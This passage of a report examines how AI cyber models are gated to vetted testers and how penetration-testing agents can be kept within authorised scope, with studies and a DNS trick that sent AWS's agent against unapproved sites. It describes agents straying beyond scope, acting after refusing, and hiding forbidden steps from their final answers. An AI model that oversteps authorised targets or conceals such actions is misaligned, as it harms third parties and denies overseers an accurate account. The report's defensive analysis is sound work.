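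The October list prohibits six things in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. Ransomware code and mass exfiltration no longer appear by name. Most of the new items describe harm to someone, whereas writing ransomware code is a technique that a red team might use to rehearse an attack on dummy files. The Red Team tier explicitly covers imitating attackers and developing offensive tools.

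Approved users still face limits beyond those listed, because both lists give only examples and Anthropic's general usage policy applies in every tier. But the direction of change is fairly clear. Permission to use techniques that once had no route to approval may now depend on the tier, and the absolute limits mostly concern effects.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In May it said that its safeguards still blocked credential theft for approved users. In August it published an example in which GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that extracts protected browser data without the computer's usual permission prompt, which comes close to credential theft. The three less permissive combinations of model and access all refused. OpenAI's cyber abuse policy now covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or "in excess of granted authorization". This resembles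 British and American hacking law, which also depends on permission.

This approach suits vetted testers because extortion and mass destruction have almost no place in a permitted test. The ban on denial-of-service attacks fits less well, since it seems to rule out the controlled floods of traffic that some clients pay for to see whether their websites can withstand them. The ban on stated malicious intent will catch only attackers who state their intent. No rule bans mass exfiltration by name, which may make it easier for a red team to check whether defenders notice data leaving, but Anthropic has to rely more on monitoring to catch a thief with an approved account.

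For everyone outside the programmes, the technique still decides, because Anthropic's filters sort the work of unverified users into the four categories.

### CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled testing

Clients have their own reasons to check a testing firm. In July 2026 CREST, which accredits security firms, added an optional module on AI to its penetration testing standard. A firm that uses AI in its daily work can have independent assessors examine whether it does so securely and responsibly, then show the result to clients and regulators. Firms that don't take the module keep their ordinary membership.

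*CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) lists the first ten providers: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. Before the module, CREST published principles in March and a charter in June, which more than 100 organisations signed. Unlike the charter, which is only a promise, the module involves an outside assessment.

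The accreditation does not by itself give a firm access to any AI model, but it can help indirectly. Anthropic accepts a testing accreditation such as CREST's as proof that an applicant is a genuine testing firm, and CREST's certificates for individual testers count towards some applications. Anthropic does not ask for the AI module. That seems a missed opportunity, because a firm that manages human testers very well can still know little about supervising an agent.

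For Ashby, the module and Anthropic's approval serve different purposes. Anthropic wants to know whether a firm is likely to misuse its model, while a client mainly wants to know whether an honest firm will keep its agent under control. Neither check involves reading the contract for the next test.

### The right user and the wrong target

If Petrie entered the address of a hospital that had not agreed to a test, she would still be an approved tester. Her approval was based on her firm's past work and its answers on a form, and neither lists the systems the firm may attack today.

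Anthropic comes closest to closing this gap in its rules for in-house and government red teams, which must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. But this is a general promise about future tests, and Anthropic does not ask to see each authorisation. OpenAI recognised the same problem in May, when it wrote that wider access would require more confidence about who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

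A stolen account defeats the check because the thief uses the identity of someone who passed it. This is why both companies set strict security requirements for approved users. From 1 September, OpenAI required individuals in Daybreak to log in with hardware security keys, small devices that a thief would have to physically take. Anthropic makes Defense customers replace API keys, the secret codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days. This is safer than letting a key work for years, but GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated network attack in under six hours, so a thief with a new key would have plenty of time. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys in the Defense tier, which should help much more.

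Insiders are harder to stop because both their identity and their device are approved. If one approved user in 1,000 were willing to misuse the access, independently of the others, a firm with 75 users would have a 1 − 0.999⁷⁵, or about 7%, chance of having at least one such person. With 25 users, the chance would be about 2.5%. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but the comparison shows why lower limits on the number of users make sense for the most dangerous tier. Background checks reduce the risk further, but they reveal little about someone with no criminal record, such as the member of a Chinese-speaking espionage group who had once interned at a security company.

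An attacker could also set up a firm that looks genuine. The firm would need a year of registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and one document from recent work, such as a test report. A state intelligence service could meet these requirements. Most criminals would probably look for a stolen account or a less demanding supplier instead, so the requirements make access harder for them but not impossible.

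### Who counts as a defender

The proof required to keep out fake firms also keeps out some good testers. An independent researcher can get Anthropic's Defense tier or OpenAI's Blue, but neither is meant for advanced offensive work. If Petrie left her firm to work alone, she would lose her access to the Red Team tier, although she would be just as skilled and honest. If she then started a company with a colleague, they might have to wait a year to apply.

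This hurts both security and the researchers themselves, since independent researchers find many weaknesses that companies miss. Caution about individuals is understandable, because they have no employer to run a background check, no administrator to notice odd behaviour and usually less to lose than a firm with clients. But a researcher with ten years of confirmed bug reports has a better record than many young firms, so it would be reasonable to give such people a route to the higher tiers.

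Anthropic also weighs factors that an applicant can do little about. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both factors may well predict misuse, but a firm's country can count against it however honest the firm is, and Anthropic does not publish the countries or say how much weight it gives them.

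These decisions also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. If a security company gets a powerful model months before its rivals, it can find more vulnerabilities and sell better products. The AI companies profit as well, since they can still charge for restricted models.

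OpenAI has tried to answer this criticism. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI prefers clear, objective criteria that computers can increasingly apply. That is a good principle, but its current help page still describes a review that weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hardly objective. Anthropic reserves more discretion, yet its detailed list of evidence gives a small firm a better idea of what to prepare.

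Money is another obstacle, and the companies have done more about this one. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) had announced a $35 million fund for open-source software security. A subsidy helps a water company that could not otherwise pay, though the AI company still chooses who receives it.

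Outsiders object to a company deciding alone who can use such models. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that release decisions are more than one company's responsibility and will probably lead to regulation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, points out that restricted release makes it harder for independent experts to check a company's claims about its model. Her objection is strongest for the models with the most dramatic claims, because usually the fewest people can test them.

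Government control would not necessarily end disputes over who should have access. In June the Trump administration restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking it to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. The US government now helps vet applicants for Anthropic's Specialized tier, so a foreign operator of critical systems may need US approval.

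*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the blocked security specialist's account, compares Anthropic's programme to the rules for banks because the programme ties offensive research to a verified identity. American law makes banks verify their customers, and a bank cannot escape liability by deliberately ignoring what a customer does. The main difference is that legislators and regulators tell banks what to check, while AI companies have mostly decided for themselves.

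### What the programmes have achieved so far

The best argument for vetting is that a filter alone would block Petrie completely. With vetting, a tester who proves her identity can use the most capable models, and the company doesn't have to offer the same help to everyone who copies her wording. Incident responders also benefit, because Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days.

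Vetting also creates accountability. A firm that is banned loses an approval that took time to earn, while an attacker with an anonymous account can open another. A company officer has to sign off on any managed service. A red team that has promised to obtain permission for every test would also find it harder to persuade a court that it didn't know permission was required.

Some evidence suggests that selected defenders have used their access well. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of all these vulnerabilities have so far been rated critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number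 of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

Those large numbers count discovered vulnerabilities, which remain dangerous until someone repairs them. They also come mostly from large organisations examining important software, so they provide little evidence about whether vetting works for small penetration testing firms. The evidence for testers is mainly testimonials from satisfied customers. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, says in OpenAI's August announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort.

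Figures on admissions are scarce. Glasswing began with about 50 participants, and Anthropic added 150 organisations in June, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it does not appear to have published how many it admitted. Anthropic has said it expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, but did not estimate how many.

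Anthropic's published waiting times are targets. It aimed for two business days under the old programme and seven at the October launch, before it set separate targets for each tier. It has not said how long the delayed Red Team reviews take.

The biggest gap is in data on misuse. Neither company appears to have published how many approved accounts attackers have stolen, how many approved users have attacked systems without permission, or how often it has withdrawn access. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can tell how much weight to give an approval as evidence, since that depends on how few attackers have one. Yearly counts of applications, approvals and withdrawals would be a start, and the companies could publish them without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

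## Tying an agent to the systems it may test

If Petrie mistypes one digit of an address, her agent may attack a stranger's machine, and her approved account with the AI company will not prevent it. Preventing it takes a control that compares each action with what Ashby agreed to. The easiest control to set up is an instruction from Petrie telling the agent to test only the machines on a list she provides. Researchers have measured how well such instructions work.

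### How often agents leave their scope

In the *Beyond Automation* experiment, 40 testers each spent eight hours attacking their own copy of the same practice network. The researchers paired them by experience and gave one tester in each pair Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model. All testers received the same written scope. The researchers also ran the agent once without a human.

| | 20 testers with AI | 20 testers without AI | Agent alone |
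|---|---|---|---|
| Left the scope | 15 | 2 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope attempts | 505 | 8 | 73 |
| Valid findings | 15.3 on average | 5.6 on average | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 | 3 | No |

With AI, testers had nearly three times as many findings but made 63 times as many out-of-scope attempts. Four testers made 87% of those attempts, but 11 of the other 16 testers with AI also left the scope. Greater access may explain part of the increase in out-of-scope attempts, since testers who never reach the internal network come across fewer forbidden machines. It cannot explain all of it, because the agent on its own made 73 such attempts without reaching that network. In another run, an agent refused to test networks outside the scope but later tested some anyway.

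The same researchers surveyed 167 people with testing experience. Among the 60 who usually hand an agent a whole goal, 43% listed straying from the scope or safety limits as a main problem. Only one of the 18 who use AI for small pieces of help did. One respondent suspected that the limits get lost when the software has to compress the history of a long session.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) puts agents under more pressure, with 30 tasks in which the only way to reach the goal is to break the rules. In one, the agent logs in to a helpdesk as an ordinary user and has to find out whether that account can read a code in a restricted ticket. The rules forbid changing who owns a ticket, but the agent can read the code only by assigning the ticket to itself. An agent that keeps to the rules should try the ordinary routes, find that they don't work, and stop.

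The eight models stayed in scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. The model with the highest rate solved only 12.2% of the tasks when no rules applied, so it may often have been too weak to break the rules. Among stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81.1% without rules and stayed in scope in 70.0% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71.1% but stayed in scope in only 34.4%, so skill evidently doesn't determine whether a model stays in scope.

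In 46 runs, the agent obtained the code by forbidden means and then did not submit it. A client who saw only the final answer would have thought the agent had followed the rules. Caldwell and colleagues found most violations by having another model read the full records. That model was somewhat too strict. A human expert agreed with 36 of the 50 violations checked and found none that the model had missed. The violation rates are also higher than a normal test would produce, because most real tasks have a permitted solution. Rewriting the rules as a formal brief, with headings for what was in and out of scope, made no consistent difference, which matters for every tester who pastes a contract into a prompt.

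### Proof that the client controls the target

A company that hosts a testing service can refuse to attack a system until the customer proves they control it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, does this with AWS Security Agent, which it made generally available on 31 March 2026 for systems in its own cloud, in other clouds and on customers' premises (AWS, 2026).

Suppose Ashby's IT manager wants to use the agent on the booking site. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* describes two ways to prove control of a public website. The manager can add a code from AWS to the domain's DNS records, which computers use to turn a name into an address, or place a file containing the code on the web server. For a site on a private network, AWS checks that the name leads to a private address. This is weak evidence of who owns the machine, though the agent also needs a connection to the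 customer's network to reach it.

The manager then sets the scope. According to AWS's *Create a penetration test*, customers list the addresses to attack and can exclude whole types of weakness or particular pages, such as one that deletes records. They can also list outside services that the agent may visit but not attack, such as a login or payment provider. The network blocks requests to any other site. If AWS detects an attempt to test somebody else's system, it ends every test running in that account.

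No one can review the agent's plan beforehand, because the agent makes it while exploring the site. Customers can watch the log and stop a test, but they cannot schedule one. AWS estimates that most tests finish within 16 hours. If Petrie used the service on Ashby's warehouse system, which she may scan only between shifts, someone would have to start and stop the test by hand.

These checks are much better than a sentence in a prompt, but controlling a domain name does not give someone the right to test the machines behind it. Proof of control over a main domain automatically covers its subdomains. If Ashby had given its supplier's payroll service the address payroll.ashby.example, proof for ashby.example would cover that service too, although Ashby cannot consent to a test of it. The manager would have to remember to exclude it.

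The check also doesn't show who placed the code. An intruder who has taken over a domain's web server can add a page to it, and so can an employee with no authority to commission a test, although AWS reasons that only the domain's owner or an authorised administrator can. The network also has to let the agent reach the login and payment providers, so some other control must keep it from attacking them. AWS leaves customers responsible for having permission to test every system that a test may affect.

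A customer who has permission but can't complete the proof may ask AWS for a manual review and explain why the test is authorised. Petrie might need this, since she has Ashby's consent but can't edit its DNS records. A person would then read her explanation and decide, and could at least ask to see the contract.

The automatic check could also fail outright. Security researcher Richard Fan manipulated DNS records to make the agent test public websites he did not control, according to *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) from IANS, a security research and advisory firm. This was one of five weaknesses he found in the service. tl;dr sec's *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester* reported in March that Fan had described four of them and was withholding the fifth because AWS had not yet fixed it. IANS recommends confirming ownership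 again before every action, because a domain name that led to the client's system when first checked may lead elsewhere hours later.

Other vendors use similar checks. Aikido's *Domain Verification* accepts DNS records or an uploaded file. Pensar's *Verifying Domains* goes further and tells customers that verification "authorizes Pensar to perform security testing". That claim is too broad because a code in a DNS record is decent evidence of consent when the right person put it there, but it cannot replace the consent of a supplier or hosting company.

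### Scope that software can enforce

Rules of engagement are written for people, and software needs more precision. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) works through an engagement letter that allows tests of every subdomain of a site, but only with two types of web request that normally read information without changing it. The letter also limits the number of requests to 10,000 and specifies who may receive the reports. The software that enforces it compares numerical addresses and ports, so someone first has to translate "every subdomain" into addresses and ports. The paper's formal contract has no rule about time, even though test dates matter in practice. Software that enforced only that contract would let Petrie's agent continue after 13 March.

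*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) does include dates. Like *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, it has the harness check every action against a digitally signed grant of permission. The grant must have a valid signature, be in date, permit the action and contain a fresh single-use number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old grant. The client must also have issued it for this particular harness. The harness's own settings must allow the action too, so Petrie can use them to narrow the scope. A single start and end date would still not express "only between shifts", so Ashby would have to issue a new grant for each gap.

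In the current version, the same secret key both creates and checks signatures. If Petrie's harness can check Ashby's grants, it can also create them, so her firm could write itself permission in Ashby's name. The paper therefore recommends a pair of keys. Ashby would keep the private key, which creates signatures, and give Petrie a public key that can only check them. Petrie would then need her client to sign the grant.

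The paper also lists tests that such a harness should pass. The harness must refuse when a website redirects the agent to another site, when a forbidden address appears in an unusual form, and when a grant has expired or been altered.

Agents also discover machines that nobody thought to list. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* suggests using a separate model to estimate the probability that a new machine is in scope. If the rules exclude staging.example.com and the agent finds internal-staging.example.com, the model might put the probability at 0.55, and the harness would then refer the decision to a person. The paper notes that this model always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas a language model might interpret a rule differently each time. But consistent answers can still be wrong, so it would be safer to refuse any machine that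 isn't explicitly on the list until the client adds it, and to use the model only to decide which requests to show the client first.

Bug bounties raise a similar problem, because an agent may have to read hundreds of companies' rules. In *Machine-Readable Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policies*, Berg (2026) proposes a common format for these rules but warns that a policy in this format proves neither ownership nor legal permission to test.

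### Blocking everything else

A firewall outside the agent's machine can check the destination of each connection against the list of permitted systems and block any that isn't on it, even if the agent has misread the scope or hidden text on a website has misled it. *Beyond Automation* recommends such limits because people could not reliably keep the agents in scope.

Petrie's firewall would work well until her agent broke into the forgotten server. The agent could then send its commands to that server, which would make the next connection. The only traffic through the firewall would be permitted traffic to a machine on the list. If the agent tried the stored password on the payroll service, the login would come from Ashby's own network, where employees use the service every month. Penetration testers normally work this way. One tester in *Beyond Automation* had the agent explore the internal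 networks from a server it had just taken over.

Ashby can close the gap by blocking its servers from contacting the payroll service during the test. This makes the test slightly less realistic, but the supplier has not agreed to take part. So Ashby has to enforce some of the scope itself, however careful Petrie is.

Firewalls that check addresses also miss forbidden actions on permitted machines. In the helpdesk task, the agent breaks the rules without leaving the website it is supposed to test. Caldwell and colleagues classify only two of their 30 tasks as moves from one host to another. Stopping such actions requires rules about particular pages, like AWS's exclusions, or a test account with fewer rights. In both cases, the client must know in advance which functions are dangerous.

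An agent can also do great damage without breaking any scope rule. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho gave four models 30 minutes each on a business website and on a simulated water-treatment plant. Everything on the target machine was in scope. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the service still worked and, at the plant, whether the chemical levels were safe. Claude Haiku found eight of the plant's ten weaknesses, but the plant passed only 17% of the checks. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found eight of the website's eleven weaknesses without taking it offline, but it exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeat views of the same record. The two models that caused no measured harm in either scenario found at most one weakness in each.

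This was a student pilot with one run per model and scenario, so the figures are weak evidence of which model is safest, but they do show how different the harms can be. A traffic limit might have helped the plant, but it would not necessarily have protected the personal records, which an agent can copy in a few large requests.

Fan saw a related problem in the AWS agent, which sometimes checked for a database weakness with a command that deletes a table. AWS gives almost exactly this example in its guidance on what the agent should avoid, and says the agent should read the database's version number instead. AWS also sensibly recommends testing a separate copy of the system before it goes live, but a copy may lack the forgotten servers and stored passwords that Ashby most needs to know about.

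### Who approves a risky step

Petrie's approval of each exploit protects against accidents but not against malice, since a criminal would approve the attack. Happe and colleagues therefore call human approval a safety measure and not a security measure. Asking for approval more often or explaining the risk more clearly would not stop a criminal, who intends the attack.

Even honest operators miss many out-of-scope actions. The 20 testers with AI in *Beyond Automation* stepped in 1,131 times to steer, approve, correct or restrict their agents, yet 15 of them left the scope. When one tester explicitly forbade the machines that the agent had suggested, the agent obeyed, but this safeguard requires a person to notice every such suggestion. The testers averaged about 25 out-of-scope attempts each. If a person had an independent 95% chance of catching each of 25 forbidden requests, the chance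 of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

People also get worse at checking requests as the number grows. OWASP, a software security non-profit, warns of this "approval fatigue" in its 2026 guidance, according to *The Harness Is the Hard Part of Agentic Pentesting* (2026), an article in The Hacker News promoting the testing company Pentera. OWASP recommends that software outside the model check privileged actions just before they run. Petrie would then not have to compare addresses and could concentrate on questions that need judgement, such as whether an exploit might crash the warehouse system.

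Approval could offer some protection against malice if it came from someone the operator does not control. If Ashby's IT manager had to approve each new machine with Ashby's private key, Petrie could not attack a different company by clicking "yes". But this would only work if she could not modify the harness.

### Keeping a record

A log may be the only way to discover that an agent broke a rule, though it cannot stop the action. The records of the 46 runs from *ScopeBench* contained forbidden requests that the final answers did not reveal. AWS logs the requests its agent makes, the responses it receives and the weaknesses it finds.

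A test can leave many records and still be hard to check. In *Beyond Automation*, the testers with AI left 2,250 files, and the evidence for one finding was often spread over several. Reviewers rejected a quarter of the findings those testers submitted. One report named the wrong machine as the source of some passwords. At Ashby, a mistake like that could send the IT manager to repair the wrong server. A useful log links each finding to the commands that produced it and each command to the permission that covered it.

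The log also has to be hard to change. In a hash chain, every entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so editing or deleting an entry breaks the chain from that point on. An operator who holds the whole log could still rebuild the chain with false entries. If Petrie sends Ashby the latest fingerprint every hour, Ashby can detect a rebuilt log because it won't match the fingerprints already sent. An attacker has no reason to keep such a log or send anyone its fingerprints.

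### Asking whether an attack is a test

If Ashby's staff notice a scan of the website at two in the morning, they need to know whether it is Petrie's. Test traffic can include information that identifies its source. *Attribution of Internet Probes* (Vyncke, 2023) describes how researchers who send unsolicited traffic across the internet can identify it as theirs. The document, RFC 9511, is informational and not an official internet standard.

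The sender publishes a small text file at a fixed location on a website, with a contact and an expiry date. The traffic may contain a link to the file, or an email address or phone number. Otherwise, the recipient looks up the domain name for the sender's IP address and checks that website for the file. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does something similar for its scans of British systems, according to a draft by the IETF, the body that develops internet standards.

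Petrie could use this for her scan of the booking site, but it would not cover what her agent does later from inside Ashby's network, since that traffic comes from Ashby's machines. A label also proves very little by itself. An earlier draft, IETF's *Probes Attribution* (2023), expects only well-meaning researchers to use the method but acknowledges that anyone could. Staff should therefore use the label to find out who claims to be testing, and then ask their own IT manager whether the claim is true.

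A covert red team would ruin its exercise by labelling its traffic, because staying hidden is part of the job. *PentestJudge* (2025), which uses a language model to grade testing agents, includes criteria for staying undetected, such as whether the agent checked for software that detects intruders and avoided starting unnecessary programs.

These teams can use a contact instead of a label. A few people at the client know about the exercise, and defenders who find something serious report it to a manager who can ask one of these contacts. The contact should check the particular event, because if a real criminal broke into Ashby during a red-team exercise, "yes, we have testers in this week" would be a dangerous answer. To check, the contact needs the testers' addresses and a current log that shows whether they touched that machine at that time. The log is more necessary when the tester is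 an agent that acts several times a second, but an agent can also keep one more reliably than a busy person.

Lin and colleagues used this kind of arrangement when they tested the university network, with a member of the IT department watching the logs for problems. No agent went out of scope, but with so few agents it is hard to say how much the supervision contributed.

### Whom these controls bind

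A hosted service can enforce its controls even on a dishonest customer. An attacker targeting a hospital through AWS Security Agent first has to get past the ownership check, and the network block and monitoring run on computers that AWS controls. Fan showed that such checks can fail, but AWS can fix them for every customer at once.

Petrie is in a different position because she runs her own harness. She can add a signed grant, a firewall and a log to make accidents less likely, but she can also remove them, so Ashby has to trust her to keep them on, except for the limits it enforces on its own network. The company behind her model could add a check on targets to its vetting of users by asking for the signed grant and comparing it with the commands the model proposes. But the company would see only the addresses her harness gives the model, and a dishonest operator could send the commands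 somewhere else.

Someone who runs both the harness and the model themselves isn't bound by these restrictions. Fan concluded that website owners can do little to protect themselves from unauthorised AI testing and depend heavily on vendors' safeguards. Those safeguards don't apply to an attacker who doesn't use a vendor's service.

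## What access restrictions do not reach: leaked tools, open-weight models and exports

Cobalt Strike, a professional testing tool from 2012, became common among criminals even though its maker sells it only to vetted customers. It lets a red team imitate an advanced attacker inside a client's network. Once the operator gets a small program called Beacon onto a machine, they can explore the machine remotely, install more software and copy data. According to the National Crime Agency, a British police body, criminals have used pirated copies since the mid-2010s.

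### How Cobalt Strike reached criminals

Fortra bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra screens every order and trial request for signs of deception, checks foreign customers against US government lists of prohibited parties, and reports all export sales to the government. The trial version is deliberately easier to detect, and the full version puts a customer identifier in the files it generates. Even so, Cobalt Strike's makers (2021) wrote that occasional misuse was inevitable.

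These checks apply only to people who ask Fortra for a copy. Criminals stole older versions and "cracked" them, altering them to run without a licence. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the ransomware families that used these cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Groups acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used cracked copies.

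On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share security information, to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies. They did not know exactly who the criminals were, but they could ask internet providers to take the servers offline. They also made copyright claims because the criminals had altered Microsoft's and Fortra's code. In June 2024, the National Crime Agency led a week of action against 690 copies at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline.

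Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell by 80% in two years. Once detected, illegal servers now stay up for an average of less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

An outside count shows a smaller drop. In Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Cobalt Strike accounts for more than half of the control servers that the security company linked to offensive tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Recorded Future attributes the change partly to slightly fewer Cobalt Strike detections and partly to tracking more tools. Both companies could be right, since Recorded Future counts legal and illegal servers together and the drop Fortra reported may have come mostly before 2024. But Cobalt Strike is clearly still common, and its leaked source code remains available.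 Attackers can also switch tools. RedGuard's share of the servers rose from about 2% to 5% in a year, and Supershell's from less than 0.5% to more than 2%.

The campaign seems to have made illegal copies less convenient without removing them, which is still useful. This result depended on a weakness in Beacon, which receives commands from a server on the internet that investigators can find and a hosting company can switch off.

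Other vendors have decided to hand out fewer copies. MDSec, which sells a rival tool called Nighthawk, does not let prospective customers run trials on their own machines, because it considers such trials one of the most likely ways for a product to leak. An AI company that keeps its model on its own computers has the same advantage, because its customers never receive a copy they could leak.

### Models that anyone can run

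The company behind Petrie's agent can read her requests, verify her firm and close her account because the model runs on its computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer cannot see the requests sent to that copy, close the user's account or take the copy back after an attack. Users can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

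Some weaker controls remain. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but deletion doesn't affect copies that people already have. The largest models also need expensive hardware. If an attacker rents it, the hosting company could watch for misuse, but the attacker can look for a host that doesn't.

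Developers of open models have not relied heavily on refusals either. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate the intrusion it suffered, has safeguards that allow help with exploit development.

Access restrictions on closed models therefore matter most while those models can do things that open ones cannot. Several groups measured that lead in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counted the months between the releases of closed models and open models of similar skill. Lyptus Research estimated the lead using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by the US standards agency NIST, fitted a trend to twelve security benchmarks. It also recorded when agents first found vulnerabilities in real software without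 human help, and when an open-weight model first did so with the same accuracy.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 291 cyber tasks | About 5.7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Finding real vulnerabilities, with most reports correct | 9.9 months |
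| Lbath and colleagues | The same, with an expert's accuracy | 13.7 months |

The last two figures depend on when somebody tried an open model on real software and published the result, so they probably overstate the difference in ability. They are also sensitive to individual sources, and leaving out the earliest one at either end changes the 9.9 months to anything from 7.8 to 15.9. AISI's method comes closer to measuring how old a closed model has to be before a free one matches it, which is what an attacker would want to know. By that measure the lag has shrunk, since AISI found 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

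AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026, and newer models have appeared since. In July the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, significantly below the newest closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in a browser component. The best earlier open model scored 24%.

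GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in August, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On CyberGym, which tests finding vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead, with 84.5% against 83.8%. Open models have nearly caught up at finding flaws, which defenders also need to do, but are further behind at exploiting them. Even in exploitation, they can trail by only a few months. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 developed browser exploits at a rate close to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier.

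A lead of a few months is considerable when models improve this fast. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model that is g months ahead can handle tasks 2^(g/4.7) times as long, which is 1.8 times for a four-month lead and 2.8 times for seven months. A model with that lead might get from Ashby's forgotten server to the contracts, when one without it could only break into the server.

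### Whom the delay helps

An attacker's wait can be shorter or longer than the lag of four to seven months between releases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes this lag from the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute by any route and from the time defenders need to put protection in place. A spy service that steals an approved user's account doesn't have to wait for an open model. A small criminal group without such access may wait longer than the lag, because it still has to set up the model and build or find a harness.

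The harness's importance could be an argument for restricting models. In the experiment described in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a system with expert help built into its harness found all nine vulnerabilities it was looking for, while the autonomous version found none. Building that harness took months of work and specialist knowledge, so an ordinary attacker without a leading model might fail. The paper argues that the most dangerous groups already have such experts, and that anyone can use a harness once it is published. But it accepts that restrictions delay particular exploits for particular products.

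Defenders need that time to repair software. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from a coordinated report of a vulnerability to a fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. They also cite a study that found a patch for office computers can then take more than six months to reach 90% of them, so the whole process can take more than nine months. If a closed model found a flaw on the day of its release, and an open model could find it seven months later, the software's maker would usually have a fix ready by then, but many machines would still lack it.

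The lag hardly matters for Ashby, because the weakness in its forgotten server is years old and has a published exploit. An attacker does not need the best current model to use it. Restricting new models protects Ashby from newly discovered flaws only if someone there installs the patches.

Open-weight models will probably match today's most capable closed models before long. If they remained four to seven months behind, one of them would get through AISI's hardest simulated network, as OpenAI's Astra models have, in the first half of 2027. AISI warns that open models may not repeat their recent large jumps on schedule, so this date is a reason to prepare rather than a forecast.

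### Restricted access, open release or contained training

Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, proposed "structured access" in 2022. As Happe and colleagues summarise it, developers should offer dangerous capabilities only through interfaces where they can monitor, record and limit use. In line with this idea, Happe and colleagues prefer controlled access to offensive models, with open models for defenders.

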